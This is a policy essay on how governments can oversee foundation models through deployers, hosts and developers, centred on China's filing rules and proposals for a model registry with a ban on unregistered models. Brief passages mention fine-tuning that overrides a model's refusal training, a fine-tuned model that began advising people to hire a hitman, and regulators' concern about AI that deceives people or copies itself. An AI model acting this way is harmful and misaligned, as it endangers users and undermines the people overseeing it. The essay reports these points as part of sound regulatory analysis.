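# Regulating foundation models through the companies that build on them

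## Foundation models, the companies that build on them, and what regulators can see

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can pay that, so most companies that sell or use AI products build on a model someone else trained.

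A bank supervisor or consumer agency usually sees AI as a finished, branded product. The underlying model may come from another company in another country, and the regulator may not know which model it is. Without that information, the regulator cannot list the products affected by a serious flaw in a popular model, or easily tell whether a fault lies in a product itself or in the underlying model. Governments have begun to write duties that would let regulators find out, some for the organisations that train models and some for the companies that build on them. Lawmakers disagree about which group should have more of the responsibility.

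Older kinds of AI were easier to oversee. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that most regulated AI before late 2022 did one narrow job inside an identifiable business's product or process, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one or predicting whether a borrower would repay. Regulators of most other complex technologies, such as cars and medical devices, could also buy the product, take it apart and test it against published science. Foundation models have no fixed use, nobody has a scientific account of how they work, and companies build the most advanced ones under trade secrecy. Governments therefore know little about them beyond what those companies volunteer.

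### Who is in the chain

A model developer trains a foundation model. A hosting provider, or host, rents its computers to others who want to run models on them. Hosts include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Nearly all AI products depend on hosts, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains.

A deployer is a company that offers or uses a product built on another organisation's model. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "deployer" more narrowly as the organisation that uses a finished AI system, and calls the company that built the system its "provider". In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the Act's wording unhelpful because it has no separate name for companies that adapt a model to a particular use.

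Some deployers, called modifiers, change the model itself, usually by training it further. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call them downstream developers, and also use the term for companies that leave the model unchanged but add software that lets it plan and use tools. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are found all over the world, and are growing in number.

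One organisation can play several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. The links between organisations are also poorly documented. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts them using more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 model developers and reaching about 9,700 organisations. The paper describes its map as incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. A regulator therefore could not rely on press releases to work out which model each product uses.

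### Three ways of building on a model

The simplest way to build on a foundation model is to call it through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to a model running on another company's computers. The deployer sends its customer's question and gets back an answer without ever holding a copy of the model. When the developer runs those computers itself, it receives every request and knows which account sent it.

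When a third party runs a foundation model, the model's developer may see nothing of how it is used. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from many developers. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to usage logs or to customers' questions and answers. But AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting in the customer's account under which Amazon keeps such data and shares it with the developer. Customers must use this setting to access certain models.

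A deployer can also run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer has no built-in way to see who uses it or for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

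Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behavior or capabilities. For example, a hospital supplier might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. A company can fine-tune a model using downloaded weights or on the developer's infrastructure. In the second case, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer provides the original model and computing power, while the customer provides specialist data and expertise. The paper's example is two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data.

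Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so regulators need to know more than which original model a company used. Williams and colleagues note that if a developer trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, someone who modifies the model could override that training. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

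### One chatbot, seen from four sides

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills. Its engineers download an open-weight model from a foreign developer, fine-tune it on several years of customer-service transcripts, and run it on chips rented from a cloud company. Customers see a chat window called "Ask Elly" on the supplier's website. The supplier is a deployer, and it is also a modifier because it fine-tuned the model.

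The developer knows how it trained the original model, what data it used, which tests it ran and where the model tends to fail, but it probably does not know that the electricity supplier exists.

The cloud company knows its customer and the traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could do for regulators, notes that they already store technical usage data for billing and for managing their machines. With that data, a cloud company could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and measure the computing power used. Inspecting the customer's code and data is a separate, more intrusive step. So the cloud company can see that the supplier keeps a few chips busy day and night, with a peak when the bills go out, but it may not know which model is running on them.

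The supplier knows what the chatbot is for, who uses it, what went into the fine-tuning, what customers complain about and which model it downloaded. But it knows only what the developer chose to publish about how that model was made.

The energy regulator's staff can type questions into the website's chat window, read the answers and collect complaints, but they can't tell from this what the product is built on.

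Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture, and that knowledge of a risk may never reach the company at the end of it. Someone may know about the risk but keep quiet for commercial reasons, someone may have created it without noticing, or it may come from a combination of parts and appear only once the product is in use. Suppose the downloaded model tends to agree with people, and the supplier's transcripts are full of staff granting refunds. Ask Elly might then promise money that the supplier does not owe. Because the developer never saw the transcripts and the supplier never studied the model's tendencies, asking either of them beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

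Real chains are often longer. If the supplier had bought Ask Elly from a software vendor, the vendor would know which model Ask Elly used, but the supplier might not.

### Notification, registration, filing and licensing

Laws that make companies report to the state go by several names, and writers on AI often mix them up. The laws differ in what the company hands over and how much the authority decides.

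- Notification means telling an authority a fact. The company does not need a reply before it carries on. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it) must tell the European Commission within two weeks at the latest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model does not deserve the stricter rules that follow.
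- Registration means entering a company, product or model in an official record, generally as a condition of doing business. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, liken it to ticking a box. The state learns who is active and can respond when something goes wrong, but it does not judge quality first. Makers of medical devices in the United States, for instance, must register with the Food and Drug Administration and list their devices before selling them.
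- Filing with assessment asks for evidence as well as facts. In China's fuller procedure for generative AI services, called filing (备案), the company assesses its own service against a published list of safety requirements, or hires an outside assessor, and submits the report. China also has a lighter local procedure (登记), whose usual English name is "registration".
- Licensing starts from a prohibition. Nobody may carry on the activity until an authority has examined the applicant and agreed. A vaccine maker in the United States submits its clinical studies and waits for the Food and Drug Administration's verdict, which may be no.

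The name a law uses does not reliably show whether it requires registration or a licence. Guha and colleagues observe that regulators do not clearly separate the two. They point to American pesticide "registration", which is in effect a licence because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. It is more useful to check whether the company must wait for approval, and whether the authority can refuse or later withdraw it. If the state can remove a model from a register, registration has some of the force of a licence, even if the company only had to submit a form to register.

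None of these tools has to inform the public. A register can be open to everyone, or confidential to the government.

### Whom a regulator can ask

A regulator who wants to know which foundation model Ask Elly is built on can ask the developer, the deployer or the host, or test the product.

The developer knows the model best, but it cannot list the users of weights it has given away, and it may be beyond the regulator's reach. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer observe in *Global AI Governance* that a country can write rules for foreign developers but have no way to enforce them, because the responsible people and the company's assets are elsewhere. This is the normal situation, since they count perhaps two to four countries as genuine "developer states" and most of the rest as "deployer states".

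There are few hosts, and they already keep records. But a cloud company that reported on all its customers would expose a great deal of confidential business that has nothing to do with AI risk. *Governing Through the Cloud* limits its proposals to the very large workloads of the most advanced models. In many cases, it would have hosts keep the records themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. A billing chatbot on a few rented chips would be far too small to be covered, and if a company runs a model on its own machines, regulators have no outside host to ask.

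Testing a product can help identify the model it is built on without relying on anyone's honesty. Developers can train a model to behave in a distinctive way that identifies it, or leave an identifying pattern in its weights, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model was derived from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that some modifications prevent identification, and that thoroughly mapping open-weight models and those derived from them would take large-scale projects.

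The remaining option is to regulate through the deployer, which regulators like because they can reach it easily. The electricity supplier has an office in the country, a name on its bills and assets that a court can seize. Like a bank or an insurer, it already has a regulator that can demand documents and whose staff know the firm. Adding a question to an existing form takes little work. But a deployer can tell the regulator which model it uses far more easily than what is wrong with it. Reed and colleagues warn that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it responsible for things outside its knowledge and control.

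### Four positions

Governments and scholars differ on how to address this problem. China regulates mainly through services offered to the general public. Its filed-model rule, set out in National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), requires a company that builds such a service on a third party's foundation model to use one already on file with the authorities. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly propose that governments keep a register of the most advanced models and penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on it. The EU AI Act places its main duties on the makers of what it calls general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and, as the European Commission explains, give the companies that build on their models enough information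 to understand what those models can and cannot do. Opponents of registration would rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance, and US federal policy is closer to their position. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order invites leading developers to share models with government evaluators and bars anyone from reading it as authority for compulsory licensing.

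## The case for oversight through public-facing services: China's rules

Chinese regulators start with products that the public can use. They hold the company offering a product responsible for what the product generates. If another company trained the underlying model, the regulators expect that model to be on file with them already.

The first argument for regulating public-facing services is that officials can keep a foreign model out of Chinese chatbots without any power over the American firm that trained it. They need power only over the start-up that wants to launch a product on it. This also puts pressure on developers without a separate law for them, because a start-up that cannot launch on an unfiled model will ask its supplier for a filing number before signing a contract. A developer that wants such customers therefore has a reason to file.

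Regulating this way can also save work, because officials examine a popular model once and hundreds of later products can rely on that examination. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (Zhu and Lü, 2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), argue that regulators need to know both who supplies a model and which products reach the public through it.

Checking only the model would miss a lot. Two companies can use the same model and give their users quite different answers, because each writes its own instructions, adds its own documents and sets its own filters. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) therefore make the "provider", meaning whoever offers the service, legally responsible as the producer of the content, whether or not it trained the model. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating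 it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

### From the algorithm register to the filed-model rule

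China's first register of this kind came from rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周 [Xie, Ren and Zhou], 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law, explains that the rules cover algorithms that generate content as well as those used in news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and online shops. Article 24 requires a provider to report its name, the form of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication within ten working days of launch. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. Both duties apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every generative AI product open to the public.

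In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise infers from the ten-day allowance in the text of the rules that the drafters had in mind a simple record made after the fact. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, studied the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual characters, so they overlap heavily with later rules on generative AI. Their main addition was to extend the duty to file to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind a service. A model developer may therefore have to file even for products it sells only to other businesses. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter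 for its products for corporate clients.

Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Article 17 largely repeats the earlier duties by requiring providers of generative AI services with public opinion properties to carry out a security assessment and complete the filing procedure from the 2022 rules. Under Article 22, a company that offers its model through an API is also a provider. On the choice of model, Article 7 requires only that providers use foundation models "that have lawful sources". It does not define a lawful source or mention filing.

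The written rules had changed little, but regulators kept the old algorithm filing and added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI. Lawyers told Bit Wise that companies now faced a "dual registration system", in which algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the new procedure involved officials testing the model directly. One lawyer said the legal text was missing because practice had started first, and that formal law-making might follow.

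The filed-model rule came in February 2024, as clause 6(a) of TC260-003, a technical document from the standards committee TC260. The document was neither a law nor a national standard, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary written the day it was published, explains why companies would follow it. Some Chinese technical documents collect good practice from industry, while others contain provisional rules that a regulator backs and expects companies to obey. TC260-003 was the second kind, because it was the only official text with any detail on the assessments that Article 17 requires.

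The self-assessment also helped enforce clause 6(a), because a company had to assess its compliance with each requirement separately. A company using someone else's unfiled model would have had to report its own breach to the regulator in writing.

Geopolitechs expected the clause, if enforced, to hurt the many Chinese start-ups then building on Llama 2, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. It thought the clause might signal that the government wanted "sovereign" models to avoid the kind of dependence China already had on foreign semiconductors. Research and development stayed exempt.

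### What carries the duty since the 2025 standard

In 2025 China replaced this provisional arrangement with a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is based on TC260-003 and keeps much of it, including the test methods, but omits clause 6(a). Its chapter on model safety covers training, outputs, monitoring, updates and the separation of computer environments, but neither that chapter nor Appendix B, which lists what assessors should check, requires a third party's model to be on file.

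Only a weak duty of disclosure remains. A service with a chat window or similar interface "shall" publish its intended users and uses in a prominent place, but only "should" publish information about the foundation model it uses. Assessors check both items, but Appendix B marks foundation model disclosure as optional, so a service can pass without it. The service must still give users a summary of the models and algorithms involved, though the standard does not specify that the summary should name whoever trained them.

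The standard does not repeat the filed-model clause or expressly withdraw it. The T in its number also means it is recommended, whereas a plain GB standard is mandatory. The stronger support for the rule therefore now comes from the notices in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announces new filings.

The latest of these, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), makes local registration the procedure for products that directly call the capabilities of a filed model, through an API or other means. A product built on an unfiled model does not fit that description. The notice also requires products already online to show the model's name and its filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This requirement is firmer than anything in the national standard about naming a model.

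Clause 6(a) barred public services from using a third party's unfiled model. Zhu and Lü write that a company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name should now look to full filing. On their account, a company that uses an unfiled model must go through this harder procedure instead of the easier one. The published rules don't make clear whether officials will accept a service built on an unfiled foreign model when it applies for full filing.

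Organisations still treat the question as relevant. In its internal form for campus projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), Peking University asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model to give the original model's name and website, and to say whether it came from inside or outside China and whether it is on file. If it is, the applicant must give the filing's holder, date and number. This is one university's form, but it dates from May 2026, six months after the new standard took effect.

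### A company going through full filing

Ask Elly, the electricity supplier's billing chatbot, would probably need full filing in China because it runs on the supplier's own fine-tuned model rather than directly calling a model that someone else has filed.

广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the industry and information technology bureau of the city of Guangzhou, sets out the official route. Other places publish their own notices. Shanghai's internet regulator, for instance, announced in April 2024 that it was accepting filings, as Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, records. In Guangzhou the supplier would go through these steps:

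1. It reports to the provincial internet office and collects a filing form.
2. It gathers the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model's safety. If either falls short, they tell the supplier what to change, and it revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
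6. The provincial office passes a successful application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical review. The supplier then receives a filing number or has to file afresh.

Companies typically complete the older algorithm filing first. They prove their identity in a national online system, then enter details of the algorithm and the products that use it. The supplier would also upload a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment and a text for the public.

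Full filing requires much more documentation. The filing covers the service's functions, how the model works, its training data and how the supplier moderates content. The supplier attaches its safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, its rules for the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions.

It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation switched on and one without. A chatbot can look safe just because a filter catches its worst answers, so the unmoderated account lets officials see what the model produces by itself.

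The 2025 standard sets the minimum requirements for the self-assessment. The blocked-keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion of state power to gender discrimination, leaking trade secrets and giving unreliable medical information. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions for which people check the answers and at least 1,000 for which software does. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of the listed risks.

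Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first bank, which contains questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second, which contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid every sensitive subject.

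Companies must also test their training data. They must drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of those items must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

The electricity supplier could do all this for its transcripts. But the standard also counts pre-training data as training data, and the supplier has never held the foreign developer's data. The standard does not explain how a company should assess data it has never held. For anyone building on downloaded weights, this may be a bigger obstacle than the question banks.

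Nearly all of these checks concern the model's responses to users. In its 2024 document, TC260 instructed providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological weapons, but the 31 risks that the question bank must cover include none of these by name.

Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to fine-tune its model repeatedly until the CAC is satisfied with its behaviour. They expected officials to prioritise content in their tests, though the CAC had published nothing about what the tests cover. Some said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the paperwork, and the practice may have varied by province. The Guangzhou guide assigns testing to both the provincial and national levels.

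The CAC stays in contact with providers after they receive a number and launch their services, much as regulators in China do with ordinary online platforms. Under the 2025 standard, a company is also expected to repeat its in-house assessment after any important update to the model.

### A company registering a product on a filed model

Things would be easier if the supplier sent customers' questions through an API to an unmodified Chinese model that its developer had already filed, but the supplier would still have regulatory steps to complete. Zhu and Lü describe a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product by calling a filed model and mistakenly believed that the developer's filing covered it. Local officials found the product during a special inspection, treated it as a generative AI service to the public and told the company to complete the proper procedure.

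A product like this normally goes through registration. The company submits much of the material required for full filing, including its user agreement, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. Under the Guangzhou guide, it does not have to submit the safety assessment report, which takes the most work. The guide describes a single route for both procedures, ending at the national CAC, but under the CAC's own notices, local offices handle registration.

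No national checklist exists, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), published by AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the process. A typical application identifies the filed model, its developer and its filing number, with proof. It also includes the API contract and a description of how data moves between the product and the model, along with any documents or tools that the company has connected to it. Local officials may test the product and ask for changes. No law sets a deadline for them, and Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months. A consultancy has some interest in making the process sound demanding, but the official guide also asks for test questions and working accounts.

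The developer of the filed model has to supply proof of filing, and Sabio recommends that the contract also require it to answer officials' queries and give notice when the model changes. The developer takes on these duties because its customers need them, so regulating the customers here also puts pressure on the developer.

A company that completes registration receives a launch number (上线编号), which it must display with the name of the model. According to the CAC, 955 products had completed registration by 31 October 2026, compared with 1,245 services that had a full filing. The products registered that summer included a customer-service assistant from the ride-hailing company Didi, which is much like Ask Elly.

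A company usually stays in registration if it only writes instructions for the model or gives it documents to consult. Fine-tuning the model may take the company out of registration, but neither the law nor the CAC has set a numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning does so.

### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars quoted in Bit Wise disagree about how much power this gives the state. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launching. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld official acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

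The wording of the law supports Zhang's view. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers back to the 2022 rules, which let a provider file after launch. The Measures deal with administrative permits in a separate article, so their drafters could have required a licence in Article 17 but did not.

Companies' experience supports Sheehan's view, at least for full filing. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company gets its filing number only after officials at both levels have approved its documents and tested its model, and officials can require changes to the model. Bit Wise likewise concludes that regulators get access before launch and can keep a product offline. One lawyer objected that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, but a company on its fourth attempt still can't launch its finished product. The government publishes only successful filings,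 so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up or are still waiting.

Some of the disagreement is probably because several procedures have similar names. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing, which the lawyers called easy. It also partly fits registration for products that call a filed model, since local offices handle it and nobody examines the model again. But Sabio warns that officials may reject a registration application if the documents do not match the product.

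Full filing is in effect a licence, because a company must wait for an approval that officials can withhold. Product registration is so far closer to licensing than its name suggests. However, Bit Wise's interviews date from 2024, and the lawyers described procedures that changed from month to month. One said that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. In August 2024, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

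### Penalties, campaigns and app stores

The Interim Measures set no fine of their own for launching a service without filing. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it.

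On 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT (解 and 赵 [Xie and Zhao], *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). It told the developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

Since then, much of the visible enforcement has come in campaigns. The CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2025. Wininger, in *China Launches Special Campaign*, describes a first phase aimed at illegal applications and the labelling of generated content. Shanghai officials targeted six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services, tools for undressing people in photographs, and tools for cloning faces or voices without permission. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the city's platforms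 took down about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) gives a national figure of more than 3,500 AI products dealt with between April and June.

The CAC opened a second campaign in April 2026, this time listing failure to file or register as its first target. By July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the regulator's statement *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). Beijing's internet office combined platforms' own checks with patrols, technical screening and tips, and had some apps removed.

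These totals show that officials are active but are a poor measure of how well the filing rules work. The 14,000 products include some with weak content filters, unlabelled generated content or manipulated training data. The CAC has not published how many lacked a filing or registration, or how many of those had named the wrong model. The figures also don't show what happened afterwards. A product that came back a week later with a filing or registration number would count the same as one that closed for good.

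App stores may be the more dependable check, because they can stop an app before anyone downloads it. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a review of generative AI filings to its store. Apple followed in November with a compliance page for apps distributed in mainland China. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that the page covers chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing. Developers must provide the compliance information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps.

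Apple may also ask a developer that uses another company's technology for the authorisation or usage agreement with that company. A signed agreement is harder to obtain than a filing number, which is easy to copy from a public list. It also shows that the model's supplier knows about the product, though it doesn't prove which model the app calls once it is running.

### Filing models that run on the phone

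Some generative AI now runs on the phone, so a user's question doesn't have to pass through a company's servers, where the provider would normally filter and log it. Regulators have responded by treating on-device services as a separate group within full filing. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such services on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, according to *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), a brief from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Three more followed in September and October.

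The 2025 standard moves the missing controls onto the device. The user must activate the service through an official channel. A safety module on the phone then checks the model's output against a keyword list and keeps a safety log, which it can upload when the phone is online or export locally. The provider must send new keywords and security patches when the phone connects, and must keep reminding users who have gone a long time without a major model update.

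In November 2026 Apple completed a further filing that extends the group beyond phones to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

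## The case for registering large models and banning unregistered ones

China's filed-model rule covers only services offered to the public. In July 2023, the month China issued its Interim Measures, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a ban that would also cover models a company buys for its own use. Governments would keep a register of the largest models, and using a large model that wasn't on it would be illegal. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, at the time. Tim O'Reilly runs a media company.

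The case for registration rests on how little governments know. Hadfield notes that the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are sure that it does, while Yann LeCun is sure that the idea is ridiculous. A government can't settle the dispute while private companies hold most of the evidence, but it can start collecting that evidence without taking a side. Hadfield also argues that a technology with so many uses may need its own rules in addition to those for each product. Governments regulate electricity directly, for instance, as well as the products that run on it.

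### A register, a disclosure and a ban

The 2023 proposal would register models whose size and capabilities exceed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Hadfield explains that the threshold marked the limit of what governments could see, and that she and her two co-authors made no claim about where danger begins. They expected the threshold to change over time.

The developer would tell the registry the model's size, training method, training data and known capabilities. Under Hadfield's 2026 version, it would also disclose the tests it has run. The developer would keep the model and the data, and it would not have to pass any test. Only the government would see the disclosures, which protects trade secrets. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration.

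The ban would enforce the register by making it illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered large model or use its services. Customers would therefore have a reason to ask their suppliers for proof of registration. Hadfield compares these customers to employers, who face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and to banks, which must check that a business is properly registered before opening an account for it.

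Like China's filed-model rule, the ban would pressure foreign developers that officials cannot reach directly. The state would need few inspectors because purchasing departments would do much of the checking.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most developers to comply, which would let law enforcement concentrate on those that did not. This argument is weaker, because a register lists only the companies that have registered, and officials would still need a customer's report or some other lead to find those that haven't.

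### What the register would record

The 2023 proposal was a short article. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details, with Hadfield as a co-author. As an example of workable thresholds, they suggest that a developer should have to register a model before giving the public access to it if any of these conditions holds:

- Training used at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's notification threshold.
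- The training data contained at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs.
- Training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes such a field easier to enter.

They picked these numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. However, the paper cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard was halving every eight to nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in September 2024 would need a sixth to an eighth as much two years later. A developer could then train an equally capable model without reaching the compute threshold, so officials would have to keep revising it.

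Each entry would give the developer's legal name and contacts, whether the model is on the market or recalled, its number of parameters, its training compute, and the amount and types of its training data. The developer would describe the model's architecture in broad terms, its main uses, and how the developer protects it from theft and monitors it after release. The developer would also share the results of any evaluations it had done and say whether the weights, training data and code are public. McKernon and colleagues leave out some details that developers would fight hard to protect or that could help an attacker, such as the sources of the training data and the locations of data centres. Developers would check their entries twice a year.

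The paper defines a register as holding information about models "and their deployers", but its recommended fields contain almost nothing about deployers. A developer would name any cloud company that runs the model, and a government could choose to ask for the developer's major clients. Even with full access to such a register, the energy regulator's staff couldn't learn from it which model is beneath Ask Elly, the electricity supplier's billing chatbot. They would have to ask the supplier, and could then read a good deal about the model in the register. The ban would help because the supplier would already have had to identify its model and check that it was registered.

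### What a customer would have to check

McKernon and colleagues would open part of the register to the public so that customers could easily check whether a model is registered. Customers could search a database in which every model has its own identifier. Developers would also receive a logo and a digital certificate, like those behind the padlock in a web browser. Businesses that used unregistered models would pay fines that rise with the scale of use and, for large organisations, with turnover. They expect the duty to work best between businesses and see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

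A customer who can't find a model in the registry can't tell whether it is illegal or just too small to need registering, because the customer has no way to measure training compute. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to their large clients that a model is either registered or demonstrably below the thresholds. Two companies with lawyers can put that in a contract, but the makers of small models, whom the thresholds were meant to exempt, would then have to keep proving that their models are small.

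The comparison with employers also has a weakness, because an employer can compare a worker's face with the photograph on a document, whereas an API customer sees only a model's name. Hadfield notes that outside auditors struggle to tell whether a developer has changed a model since the auditors tested it, or which model answered a particular question. Customers can't tell any more easily. She suggests that software might check a model's registration at every API call. That would catch a suspended registration almost at once, but the software would still rely on the name given by the model's supplier. If the electricity supplier had bought Ask Elly from a vendor, it would be relying on the vendor's word as well.

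### When officials strike a model off

If customers may not use unregistered models, officials can stop the use of a model by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". In her example, if one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that other developers had not yet tested for, the registry could quickly halt deployment.

Suspending a model from the register would also shut down every product built on it. Ask Elly would have to go offline, as would any hospital or bank system that used the same model, even though these customers had done nothing wrong. The 2023 proposal includes no grace period for moving to another model. It also makes removal from the register the minimum penalty for a deceptive disclosure, so customers would suffer for a developer's dishonesty even if the model was harmless. A fine would usually be better, and McKernon and colleagues do provide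 for fines on developers, but they would rely mainly on blocking sales. Officials might also hesitate to suspend a very widely used model because of the disruption, even though the power to suspend matters most for such models.

The proposals also leave unclear when officials may suspend a model. They keep safety standards out of the register so that registering stays easy. But an official who suspends a model as too dangerous needs some standard of danger, and will have to state it when the developer challenges the decision in court. A register that lets officials suspend models would probably need safety standards before long, which would bring it close to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues accept that licensing may follow for some uses, such as models that manage the power grid.

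### Open weights with nobody to ask

Ask Elly runs on downloaded weights, so the supplier has no seller to demand proof from. It could still look the model up in the register. If a large model was missing, the supplier could not lawfully offer a service on it. The supplier could not fill in the form itself, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. A foreign developer that earns nothing from downloads may not bother to register. For large open-weight models, the ban could therefore work much like China's filed-model rule, by stopping law-abiding companies from using unregistered foreign models.

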